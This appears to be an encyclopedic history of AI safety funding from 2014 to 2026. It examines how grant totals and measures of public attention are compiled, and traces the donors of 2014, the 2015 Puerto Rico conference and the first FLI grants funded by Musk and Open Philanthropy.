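# AI safety funding after peaks of public attention to AI, 2014 to 2026

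## What counts as safety money and as a peak of attention

AI safety funding is money for research, policy work and field-building (training people and starting organisations) meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many early donors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving by evidence and reasoning. They worried mainly about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in that movement, estimated in *Changes in Funding in the AI Safety Field* (2017) that two research institutes did nearly all the work in 2014, on about $1.75 million between them. In September 2026 one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, expected to commit over $1 billion within the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*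 (2026).

AI safety funding grew unevenly, and some of the increases came soon after the public turned its attention to AI. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, in January 2015, a few months after a wave of publicity about superintelligent machines. The British government announced £100 million for a task force on AI models on 24 April 2023, almost five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. This timing raises the question of whether the publicity brought in the money.

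Musk's gift in January 2015 cannot have caused the publicity of 2014. It is harder to tell whether the publicity caused the gift, because progress in AI could have both alarmed Musk and drawn press coverage. The British date is also less reliable because it is the date of an announcement, and a government may settle on a sum well before a minister names it in public. Going further requires a series for money and a series for attention, both of which are hard to build, dated precisely enough to show which changes first and by how long.

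### Whose money counts

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, gives yearly grant totals for 2014 to 2024, a period that includes both the publicity of 2014 and the release of ChatGPT. McAleese counts work on risks from advanced AI, especially existential risk, and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. He built the series mainly from the grant records of a few funds. The largest is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance. The next largest is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals. The FTX Future Fund made grants for a few months in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went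 bankrupt.

McAleese himself calls the totals conservative. They omit smaller funds, academic grants, most individual donors and everything that AI companies spend on their own safety teams. He estimates some of these separately, and with his figures for 2023 a compiler can arrive at very different totals:

| Scope for 2023 | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund | $80 million | $80 million |
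| Safety teams at four AI companies | $32 million | $112 million |
| Academic research, with a US National Science Foundation programme | $11 million | $123 million |
| The British announcement of £100 million | about $125 million | about $248 million |

Only the top row is based on grant records. For the companies, McAleese guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied it by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover overheads, which gives a range of $19 million to $54 million. The academic figure is even less certain. Excluding the National Science Foundation's $10 million, his best guess is $1 million a year, with a range from $220,000 (counting only academics close to effective altruism) to $64 million (counting everyone whose work might bear on the problem). The British sum was a promise with no yearly schedule, so putting all of it in 2023 is certainly wrong.

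The kinds of money counted can therefore determine whether safety funding appears to rise after a peak of attention. With governments included, safety money appears to jump in 2023, after ChatGPT, but a single announcement makes up about half of that year's total. With philanthropy alone, the conclusion depends on what a handful of donors did. A sound comparison examines each kind of money separately. Election spending also needs its own category, because it buys influence over who governs and doesn't directly fund safety work.

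Even within philanthropy, the same dollar can be counted twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2023. To avoid this, McAleese subtracts those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total. The National Science Foundation programme raises the same problem, since Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of its $20 million.

Two of McAleese's other decisions change the shape of the curve more. He estimates that the FTX fund gave about $32 million between February and August 2022, but warns that the figure may be too high if many of the grants never reached the recipients. He also leaves out a 2021 cryptocurrency donation to FLI worth $665 million, about twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in its history. Including it would put the largest year of the decade between the attention peaks of 2014 and late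 2022. Leaving it out is defensible in a series about grants, because FLI had received the money but not yet granted it. But for a reader who wants to know when wealthy people decided to give, the series omits the largest decision of the period.

### Which year a grant belongs to

A pledge is a promise of money, a grant is a formal award, and a payment is money that has changed hands. The three amounts can differ widely. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest by a platform for funding safety projects, relays a September 2026 report on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had announced commitments of $815 million, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and disbursed nearly $200 million across all its programmes, most of which have nothing to do with AI safety. A chart of the foundation's giving could correctly use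 either the commitments or the payments, though the first figure is about four times the second.

Multi-year grants also distort the curve. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. McAleese counts such grants in full in the year of the award, and he cites them as the reason Open Philanthropy's totals swing so much. Suppose a funder made this grant in 2021 and its other grants came to a steady $10 million a year. If the whole grant is counted in 2021, the funder's total goes from $10 million in 2020 to $21 million in 2021 and back to $10 million in 2022. If the grant is spread evenly over five years, at $2.2 million a year, the total rises to $12.2 million in 2021 and stays there through 2025. The whole series grows by about $13 million in an average year, so the way one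 grant is counted can create or hide most of a year's growth.

CEA instead counted money when the work took place in its estimate for 2014 to 2017. FLI awarded its first round of grants in 2015. CEA assumed that the grantees spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because money takes months to pass through a university's administration. The same grants would therefore all appear in 2015 if counted when awarded, but CEA's estimate spreads them over 2016 and later years.

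Decision dates, where they are recorded, are better than payment dates for judging whether public attention led to funding. Open Philanthropy was still paying out the Berkeley grant in 2023, so a series based on payment dates would show $2.2 million arriving in the year after ChatGPT's release, even though Open Philanthropy had committed the money well before then. Payment dates are useful for measuring how much work the field could afford at a given time.

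Switching between compilers partway through a series is riskier than using either one's convention throughout. McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety in 2023 at about $46 million. Manifund puts the same organisation's giving in 2025, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, at $409 million. The second figure is almost nine times the first, but the two differ in scope. Manifund added up everything on the public lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient Giving itself reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 under the heading of technical AI safety, security and field-building. Those two figures come from one compiler using one definition, and they show that giving doubled in a year. The rise from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 reflects a change in definition as well as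 in giving, and the published totals do not show how much is due to each.

The grant lists also change over time. In autumn 2026, Manifund saw the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fall from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified grants. Some large grants are never listed. Coefficient's public database omits its biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution.

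### Measuring attention

An attention peak is a period of weeks or months when news coverage of AI, searches for it, or its salience in polls is much higher than before. Salience is how important people say an issue is to them compared with other issues.

News coverage has the longest record of any measure of attention. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) analyzed more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people to rate each paragraph for relevance. After discarding the irrelevant ones, they divided the number of articles left in each year by the total the newspaper published that year. This share fell from 1987 to a low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009.

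Public attention to AI had already been rising for five years by 2014, so a peak that year has to stand out from that trend and not only from the quiet 1990s. Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the rise unclear. They note that it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where AI researchers discussed the long-term effects of their field. Even then, it was hard to separate the effect of technical progress from that of organised concern.

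A newer series, from Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), begins where that one ends. Shen searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 for those with at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words for risk, such as "danger", "fear" or "crisis". Their share of all the articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, about 25-fold, with the sharpest increase after 2022. The two series cannot be joined because they use different newspapers, and because the earlier one counts any relevant mention of AI while Shen's also requires a word for risk.

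Shen's filter also lets in articles that aren't about harm from AI. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics by their vocabulary and checked the 20 most typical articles in each. In four of the topics, only 7 of the 80 articles checked dealt with a harm from AI, so Shen dropped those topics from the later analysis. The yearly shares come from the earlier count, which includes them.

The volume of AI coverage is also a poor guide to its subject. When Shen matched the remaining topics to a standard list of AI risks, they fell under misinformation, misuse, privacy and economic harm. None fell under safety failures of AI systems, the category nearest to what safety donors fund. The sample included stories about extinction, but they were not distinctive enough to form a topic. Opgenhaffen and co-authors found that coverage in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1985 and 2020 was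 more optimistic than pessimistic, and most prominent under headings such as work, art and education. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, describe the tone of three leading American dailies as cautious, with more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. In Fast and Horvitz's older series, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control over AI rose to more than three times its 1980s level, but they counted only 231 mentions in thirty years, enough to show a long-term rise but far too few to date a peak.

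Search data reflect what ordinary people want to know better than article counts do, and monthly search data can date a jump far more precisely than yearly article counts. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026) explains that Google does not release its raw search logs. Its public tool gives only the relative popularity of terms the researcher chooses in advance, and a list drawn up before November 2022 would not have included "ChatGPT". A search for that word also doesn't necessarily reflect a view on AI risk, since the person may only want help with homework.

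*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how the public responds to AI innovation, tries to avoid the problem of scale by merging American search data for 20 AI terms into one index. The index captures 58.8% of the variation among the terms. As a check, the study compares the index with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, and reports a correlation of 0.57. But the comparison has only three data points, and two unrelated series of that length would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time. The check is therefore almost no evidence for the index.

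Pollsters can ask about salience directly, but many well-known results measure agreement instead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A voter who agreed might still rank AI below prices, crime and health care, and only the ranking would show salience. Polls are also infrequent. *Coupled-NeuralHP* identifies Pew's panel as the only nationally representative survey on AI attitudes with stable wording from wave to wave, and even that gave the study just three dates, too few to show the month in which concern rose.

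All three measures track public attention or what editors print for the public. The money came mostly from a small number of people, several of whom had followed AI for years, and a search index doesn't show what Moskovitz or Tallinn was reading in a given month. A peak in the data at best suggests that such donors and their advisers were also hearing more about AI.

### Four possible relations

A funding surge is a rise in yearly safety money well above the trend before it. Four relations could put one near a peak of attention, and more than one may hold at the same time:

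- Attention first: publicity about AI brings in new donors or moves existing ones to give more.
- Money first: donors pay for research, books, open letters and press work, and these produce the publicity.
- Common cause: progress in AI itself raises both attention and giving.
- Donor wealth: giving rises because a few committed donors have grown richer, whatever the newspapers print.

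## Before 2015: the first donors and the publicity of 2014

By April 2014 four small organisations were working on risks from advanced AI, and at least three of them already had donors. Most of that year's publicity came later, so it can't explain why the first donors gave, though it may explain why others joined them. It is also possible that the early donors funded work that later made the news.

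### The first donors

The oldest of the four is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By 2014 its staff worked mainly on mathematical problems in making very capable AI systems safe. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an early backer. In February 2006 he offered $100,000 to match other donors' gifts, and in May 2007 he supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 from his foundation and $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn's total runs to 2026, but Thiel appears to have stopped giving to the field in 2015 (according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*), soon after the public took notice of it.

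AI safety was a small part of Thiel's philanthropy. In 2014 his foundation paid MIRI $250,000 out of $7.96 million in grants, according to the Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* (2015). The foundation gave more than twice as much to the SENS Foundation, which funded research on ageing. But the $250,000 was a fifth of MIRI's donations that year. MIRI's other large gifts came from a few people. Its *2014 review* (2015) lists $200,000 in matching funds from Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall, and about $105,000 from Jed McCaleb, the developer of the Ripple payment system.

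ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's tax filings, which give these figures:

| Year | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,238,000 | $948,000 |

Donations to MIRI fell by 7% in 2014, even as AI risk got more publicity. MIRI attributes the fall to a single gift of about $525,000 from McCaleb in 2013, and reports that donations grew slightly if his large gifts in both years are excluded. Its managers had also dropped an ambitious fundraising target to concentrate on recruiting researchers. The 2014 total is therefore weak evidence about whether people had become more willing to give. MIRI wasn't short of cash, since it spent about half of its donations in 2013 and three-quarters in 2014. It blamed the slow growth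 of its research on having too few staff to organise recruitment.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, received only about a fifth of its income from private donors between 2005 and 2016. Its first backer was James Martin, a writer on technology who paid through the Oxford school that bears his name. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, but the school continued to pay through a separate programme on future technology. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the school's funding at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012 and £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin added £0.9 million for a project on the catastrophe models that insurers share.

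Most of this money was not originally given for AI safety. Martin and his school funded FHI to study the long-term future in general. Its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement, and its staff did not choose AI as a main topic until about 2011.

In April 2014, FHI had twelve staff and a budget of about £700,000 a year (roughly $1.2 million), according to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014). Nick Beckstead was a researcher at FHI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh managed much of its daily work. Over 80% of the budget came from two large projects, due to end in August 2015 and April 2016, and FHI had about £100,000 in reserve. Lack of money limited its work. About eighteen months earlier, FHI had found four applicants it wanted to hire but could pay for only one. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a shortage of suitable people would become a bigger problem than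 lack of money only if FHI received something like £2 million at short notice.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was also helping to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees had co-founded CSER in 2012, but it still had no research programme in April 2014 because the European Research Council had turned down a large application. It had £60,000 in seed money from Tallinn, another £24,000, and a commitment of £50,000 a year that it expected to last three years. Its staff were preparing a £1.5 million application to a foundation and expected an answer in November.

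FLI, the youngest of the four, started in 2014. Its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, Tallinn. Tallinn had given money to MIRI and helped found both CSER and FLI before most of the year's publicity.

### What the field spent in 2014

CEA's estimate of $1.75 million for the whole field in 2014 dates from February 2017. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reprints it with the method. The compiler included organisations described, by themselves or by people in the field, as working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If an organisation had wider interests, he counted a share of its budget, which he judged from its list of projects. The 2014 total consists of about $950,000 for MIRI and $800,000 for FHI.

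The MIRI entry matches the $948,000 in its tax filing. The FHI entry is less certain because it came from a conversation and is about two-thirds of the budget that Ó hÉigeartaigh described. Some FHI staff worked on insurance, technology policy and other risks, so two-thirds may be too high. The share chosen doesn't change the total much, which would be about $1.5 million with half of FHI's budget and about $2.1 million with all of it.

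AI Impacts also lists what the estimate leaves out. The largest omission is ordinary computer science research on topics such as verification, which means proving that a program behaves as its designers intended. Some of that work may have been useful for AI safety, but the researchers had other aims and other funders. The estimate also omits CSER, whose seed money was too small to change the total much. Even with CSER included, the people who worked on AI safety under that name spent less in 2014 than a single large university grant can provide.

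### The publicity, event by event

The first big AI story of 2014 was Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general-purpose AI, for a reported £400 million. The news broke on 26 January. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, so coverage of the takeover also mentioned the dangers of AI. No safety organisation arranged the deal, but the donors and researchers had been following DeepMind for years before the sale made it famous. Thiel, Tallinn and Elon Musk had all invested in the company. According to Sandberg, its co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken in January 2011 at FHI's first conference devoted to AI.

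On 19 April The Huffington Post published a short article on the risks of AI by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Independent ran a version on 1 May. The four scientists used the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, as an occasion to raise the subject, and complained that almost nobody outside a few nonprofit institutes did serious research on it. They named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI.

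Tegmark was the only FLI founder among the four authors, though the other three joined its scientific advisory board. FHI also had a connection to Russell, who had given the keynote address at a conference it hosted in September 2013. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that FHI's efforts to raise awareness had led to Russell's active involvement, but this is FHI's own account of its influence, given in a conversation about how much more money it could use. An opinion article also costs almost nothing to write, and Hawking's name was probably enough to get it printed. Funded organisations helped bring the authors together around the subject, which is much less than commissioning the article.

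Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out between July and September 2014, according to Timelines Wiki, and became a bestseller. Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people might be very hard to control, and that this problem has to be solved before anyone builds them. He had begun a book on existential risk in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became its own book. FHI circulated an early manuscript at the January 2011 conference.

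The publication of Bostrom's book was the only event of the year that clearly came out of a funded organisation. Bostrom ran FHI, his colleagues there discussed the drafts, and FHI's grants paid for his time. In 2014 his salary apparently came from the Martin School's programme on future technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh named him as one of only two FHI researchers who could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The funding came at least five years before the publicity, but largely from a university school with a broad interest in the coming century. Thiel and Tallinn, the donors most concerned with AI, were mainly backing other organisations.

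Musk's best-known warnings came after *Superintelligence* was published. In early August he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October, at a symposium of MIT's aeronautics department, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. He made neither warning through a safety organisation, though CSER (2015) described him as its adviser in January 2015. His recommendation is the clearest case in 2014 of work at a funded institute leading to a famous person's warning. It doesn't show that the book first alarmed him, because he had already invested in DeepMind.

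On 2 December the BBC published an interview in which Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He was answering a question about the new software that helped him communicate, which used a simple form of AI. Hawking had put his name to much the same view in the spring. The BBC brought the warning to a large audience without help from a donor or a safety organisation.

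MIRI's record also suggests that its donors did not pay for the publicity. MIRI reported that its outreach declined in 2014 while public outreach about its concerns "massively increased", mostly through the efforts of others. It credited Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, CSER and FLI. Tallinn backed both CSER and FLI, so some donor support reached people talking to the public. FHI had also paid for press attention on a small scale. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that FHI had once flown in a journalist, whose reports brought it coverage in *The Atlantic* and elsewhere, and that it would do more of this with another £60,000 or so.

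### How much did coverage rise?

The Future of Humanity Institute counted over 1,000 media pieces about its research in 2014 and called *Superintelligence* the highlight of the year. It gave no count for 2013, so the figure shows heavy coverage but not whether coverage rose. Some of the pieces may have been about automation and unemployment rather than dangerous machines. The same Oxford programme on future technology had produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, which journalists cited widely.

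The New York Times series that Fast and Horvitz compiled doesn't settle whether 2014 was an attention peak either, because coverage of AI had already been rising for years. The case for a peak therefore depends on dated events and on the judgement of people in the field, several of whom were trying to get attention and had reason to think that they had succeeded. The events fall into two clusters, one in April and May around the article and one from July to December around the book, Musk and Hawking. If publicity from the second cluster brought new donors into the field, they had only a few months to decide before the year ended.

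### The position on 31 December 2014

The publicity had brought MIRI little new money by the end of the year. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that more than 80 donors took part in its winter fundraising drive, which raised $200,000. Half of that was Thiel's matching money, so everyone else gave about $100,000. MIRI ended the year with net assets of $2.2 million, enough for more than two years at its 2014 rate of spending. At FHI, the project that paid Bostrom was due to end in August 2015, and no grant income was guaranteed past April 2016.

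Outside the four organisations, the AI researcher Eric Horvitz had provided the first funding for a hundred-year programme at Stanford University on AI's effects on society. MIRI judged that two of the programme's 18 suggested research areas concerned the control of superintelligent machines, but it was unclear how soon anyone would receive money to study them. The publicity probably did not persuade Horvitz to donate, since he had organised the Asilomar meeting on the long-term effects of AI about five years earlier.

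The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in January 2015 that the AI community was taking more interest in research that FHI and its funders had promoted, and it listed Bostrom's book first among their efforts. University researchers who read the book in autumn 2014 and wanted to work on the problem had no large public call for proposals to answer. FHI had offered prizes of a few thousand pounds for dissertation abstracts, and MIRI hired researchers directly. Tallinn was paying for a conference that FLI had arranged in Puerto Rico for the first weekend of January 2015.

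## 2015: the Puerto Rico conference and the Musk-funded grants

The conference Tallinn was paying for opened in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2 January 2015. By the end of the month, its organisers had published an open letter and a research agenda, Elon Musk had promised $10 million for the research, and FLI was taking grant applications. Musk's promise was almost six times what the field had spent in 2014.

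### The conference

FLI aimed the meeting at AI researchers. It was not a publicity event, since FLI kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat what others said without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific committee. Tegmark was the only FLI founder among them, and the others included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell. CSER helped organise the meeting.

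The main sessions covered four subjects: the economic effects of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, law and ethics, and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly make themselves more capable. The first three gave researchers who considered an intelligence explosion science fiction a reason to attend. Attendees included staff from MIRI and FHI, two people sent by Open Philanthropy, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI later that year.

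The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants and credits Tallinn as the conference's sole funder. FLI spent about $145,000 on conferences in 2015, mainly this one. That was 5% of its $2.9 million in spending that year and a small fraction of the gift that followed the conference.

### The open letter and Musk's gift

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of the letter and the research agenda. The letter argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to work on making it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The agenda listed technical problems they could start on, such as proving that a program meets its specification, checking that the specification is what people actually want, and keeping control of a system once it is running. Other problems on the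 list concerned liability for accidents, autonomous weapons and the labour market.

Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to Bostrom's view of superintelligence, which helps explain why so many researchers signed. Conn (2015) reports in FLI's review of its year that essentially everyone at the conference had signed by the time it ended. FLI published the letter shortly afterwards, and it had 8,600 signatures by the end of the year.

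FLI announced Musk's gift on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reports Musk's explanation that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important, and "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". But Conn writes that Musk announced the donation at the end of the conference, ten days before FLI's announcement. The SuperSummary study guide gives the same order of events in its summary of Tegmark's own account, with Musk's announcement as the climax of the meeting.

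Given the earlier date, the thousands of signatures and worldwide press coverage that the letter drew came too late to have persuaded Musk. In Puerto Rico, he could have seen only the signatures of the people around him. He had spoken there on 4 January, in the session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman.

Musk was worried about AI before the conference. He had invested in DeepMind, recommended *Superintelligence* and warned about AI in public during 2014, and he was already an adviser to CSER. The researchers' agreement probably did more to convince him that money could be put to use than that AI was dangerous. This reading rests on one sentence in an announcement by FLI, which had organised the letter and wanted it to look influential. The order of events is better established: Tallinn's money paid for the meeting, the researchers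 reached their agreement there, and Musk then made his promise, which attracted news coverage itself.

### The request for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a public call for grant proposals on 22 January. It planned to award about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in this first round. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) listed grants of $100,000 to $500,000 for research projects of up to three years, and $500,000 to $1.5 million to set up a research centre on AI policy. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education. It wanted to fund work that the usual government and corporate funders would consider too speculative or too long-term.

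Researchers had less than six weeks to apply, until 1 March. Nearly 300 did, requesting $105 million in total. An initial application for a project needed only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV, so the $105 million reflects interest more than work ready to fund. Still, FHI had worried in 2014 that there would be too few suitable people for a sudden large sum.

FLI invited the stronger applicants to send full proposals by 17 May, and a review panel chose among them in late June. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation was to pay the winners from a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants on a donor's recommendation.

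Musk's terms caused a practical difficulty, according to Open Philanthropy's account of the round. FLI had to spend the $6 million at $2 million a year for three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support and generally wanted the same amount each year. Because all the projects were due to start on 1 September 2015, any that lasted less than three years would leave some of the later years' money unallocated.

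If the panel had chosen three-year projects costing $1.7 million a year and one-year projects costing $300,000 in total, it would have used the full $2 million in the first year but left $300,000 unused in each of the next two. FLI would then have awarded only $5.4 million of the $6 million. It could award the whole sum only by choosing three-year projects alone, however good the shorter ones were.

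### Open Philanthropy's decision

In 2015 Open Philanthropy was still a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Its staff knew about the arguments over AI long before the publicity of 2014. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records GiveWell's conversations with MIRI's staff and with Tallinn in 2011, and a meeting with MIRI about its strategy in 2013. But Open Philanthropy had not started an AI programme, and Howie Lempel, who handled global catastrophic risks, was looking at AI in less depth than biosecurity or geoengineering.

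He and his colleagues then began a fuller investigation. They wanted to know what mainstream computer scientists thought of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. When they learned that FLI was about to bring many of those scientists together, they paused the investigation, and Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a technical adviser, went to Puerto Rico instead.

In March, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* described the conference as a "major update" for two reasons. The open letter had made it fairly clear that a wide range of experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could start now, and Musk's $10 million had followed. Open Philanthropy now considered AI "highly important and worthy of investment".

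Open Philanthropy still ranked AI below biosecurity, its top priority and the only cause for which it was actively seeking a full-time specialist. AI shared the next tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that cut across several risks. Open Philanthropy saw few people or organisations in AI safety to fund, and it did not know what funding opportunities would remain after Musk's gift.

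Open Philanthropy looked for causes that other funders neglected, so publicity could count against giving if it brought in enough other donors. Musk's gift therefore gave it a reason to wait as well as a reason to take AI more seriously. The same update applied this reasoning to biosecurity. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa had drawn attention to the subject, and the staff planned to watch whether new money reduced the need for their own in some areas of the work.

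Lempel read the initial proposals with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and they concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 at the panel's meeting in late June, enough to cover all the proposals the panel had judged strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August, so a time series that used the award date would place the decision one to two months late.

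Open Philanthropy's money also eased the problem with Musk's yearly limit, because it could pay for shorter projects. Lempel helped rework the budgets of about ten other projects to fit a three-year schedule.

By September Open Philanthropy had raised AI's priority again. Another *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) from GiveWell listed further investigation of AI risk, and possibly a full-time hire for it, among Open Philanthropy's top priorities. Open Philanthropy hired Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition, and made AI a major priority for 2016.

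### The awards of 1 July

FLI announced 37 grant winners on 1 July. Musk contributed $6 million and Open Philanthropy $1,186,000, for a total of $7,186,000, which FLI reported as $7 million or $7.1 million. Some coverage credited Musk with the whole amount. For example, Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, treated it as part of Musk's $10 million, although he named Open Philanthropy as a partner. Attributing the $7 million to Musk and then adding Open Philanthropy's grant counts about $1.2 million twice.

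The awards that FLI listed in its annual report add up to less:

| Kind of award | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4.76 million |
| Research centre | 1 | $1.50 million |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million |
| All awards | 37 | $6.70 million |

The Future of Life Institute's current description of the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a third total, $6.5 million. FLI does not reconcile the three totals. Its wording in 2015 suggests that the awards were not yet final. In August, its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) referred to teams to which it planned to award $7 million, and the annual report lists amounts "recommended". Some grants may have been reduced or cancelled.

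Bostrom received by far the largest award, the call's maximum of $1.5 million, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The timing suited FHI, because the grant that paid for his time was due to end in August. MIRI won $250,000 for mathematical work on superintelligent systems and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI. Together, these three awards made up 27% of the money, so a good part of the first public competition for AI safety grants went to the two institutes that had made up almost the whole field in 2014.

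Most of the rest went to university computer scientists, many of them new to the subject. Russell won $342,727, the largest project grant, for work on aligning AI systems with human values. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how a system could infer what people value from their behaviour, and Paul Christiano at Berkeley received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human overseer would have told them to do. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University planned to build systems that explain their decisions. MIRI's mathematicians planned to develop simplified models of an agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers correct its goals.

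Several grants had less to do with the concerns of the early safety donors. Heather Roff received one to study human control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb received one to study the economic effects of AI. A narrow definition of AI safety would exclude some of this work.

Many of the grants were small. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), the $49,310 for AI Impacts and another $8,700 from FHI paid for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy later noticed that several three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student.

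### Weaknesses that Open Philanthropy recorded

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the round overall, but said the main risk was that the research would not help. It also thought some winners would have found money elsewhere, and it saw a small risk that more attention to AI risk would lead to badly designed regulation.

It had several complaints about the process. When it read the initial proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the number FLI had estimated to be high-quality. FLI relied on volunteers and had a tight schedule. Some applicants were unsure which topics were eligible, or whether their universities could accept a 15% limit on overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for its general costs.

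FLI had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants talked of withdrawing because the possible grant no longer seemed worth writing a long proposal, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most of the recent progress in AI. Only one of the 37 winning projects mentions deep networks in its title. That project, led by Fuxin Li at the Georgia Institute of Technology, received $121,642 to study how to predict when such a network will be wrong. Other projects may have used deep learning without naming it in their titles, but the grants went mostly to other kinds of research, even though the advances that made AI newsworthy came largely from deep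 learning.

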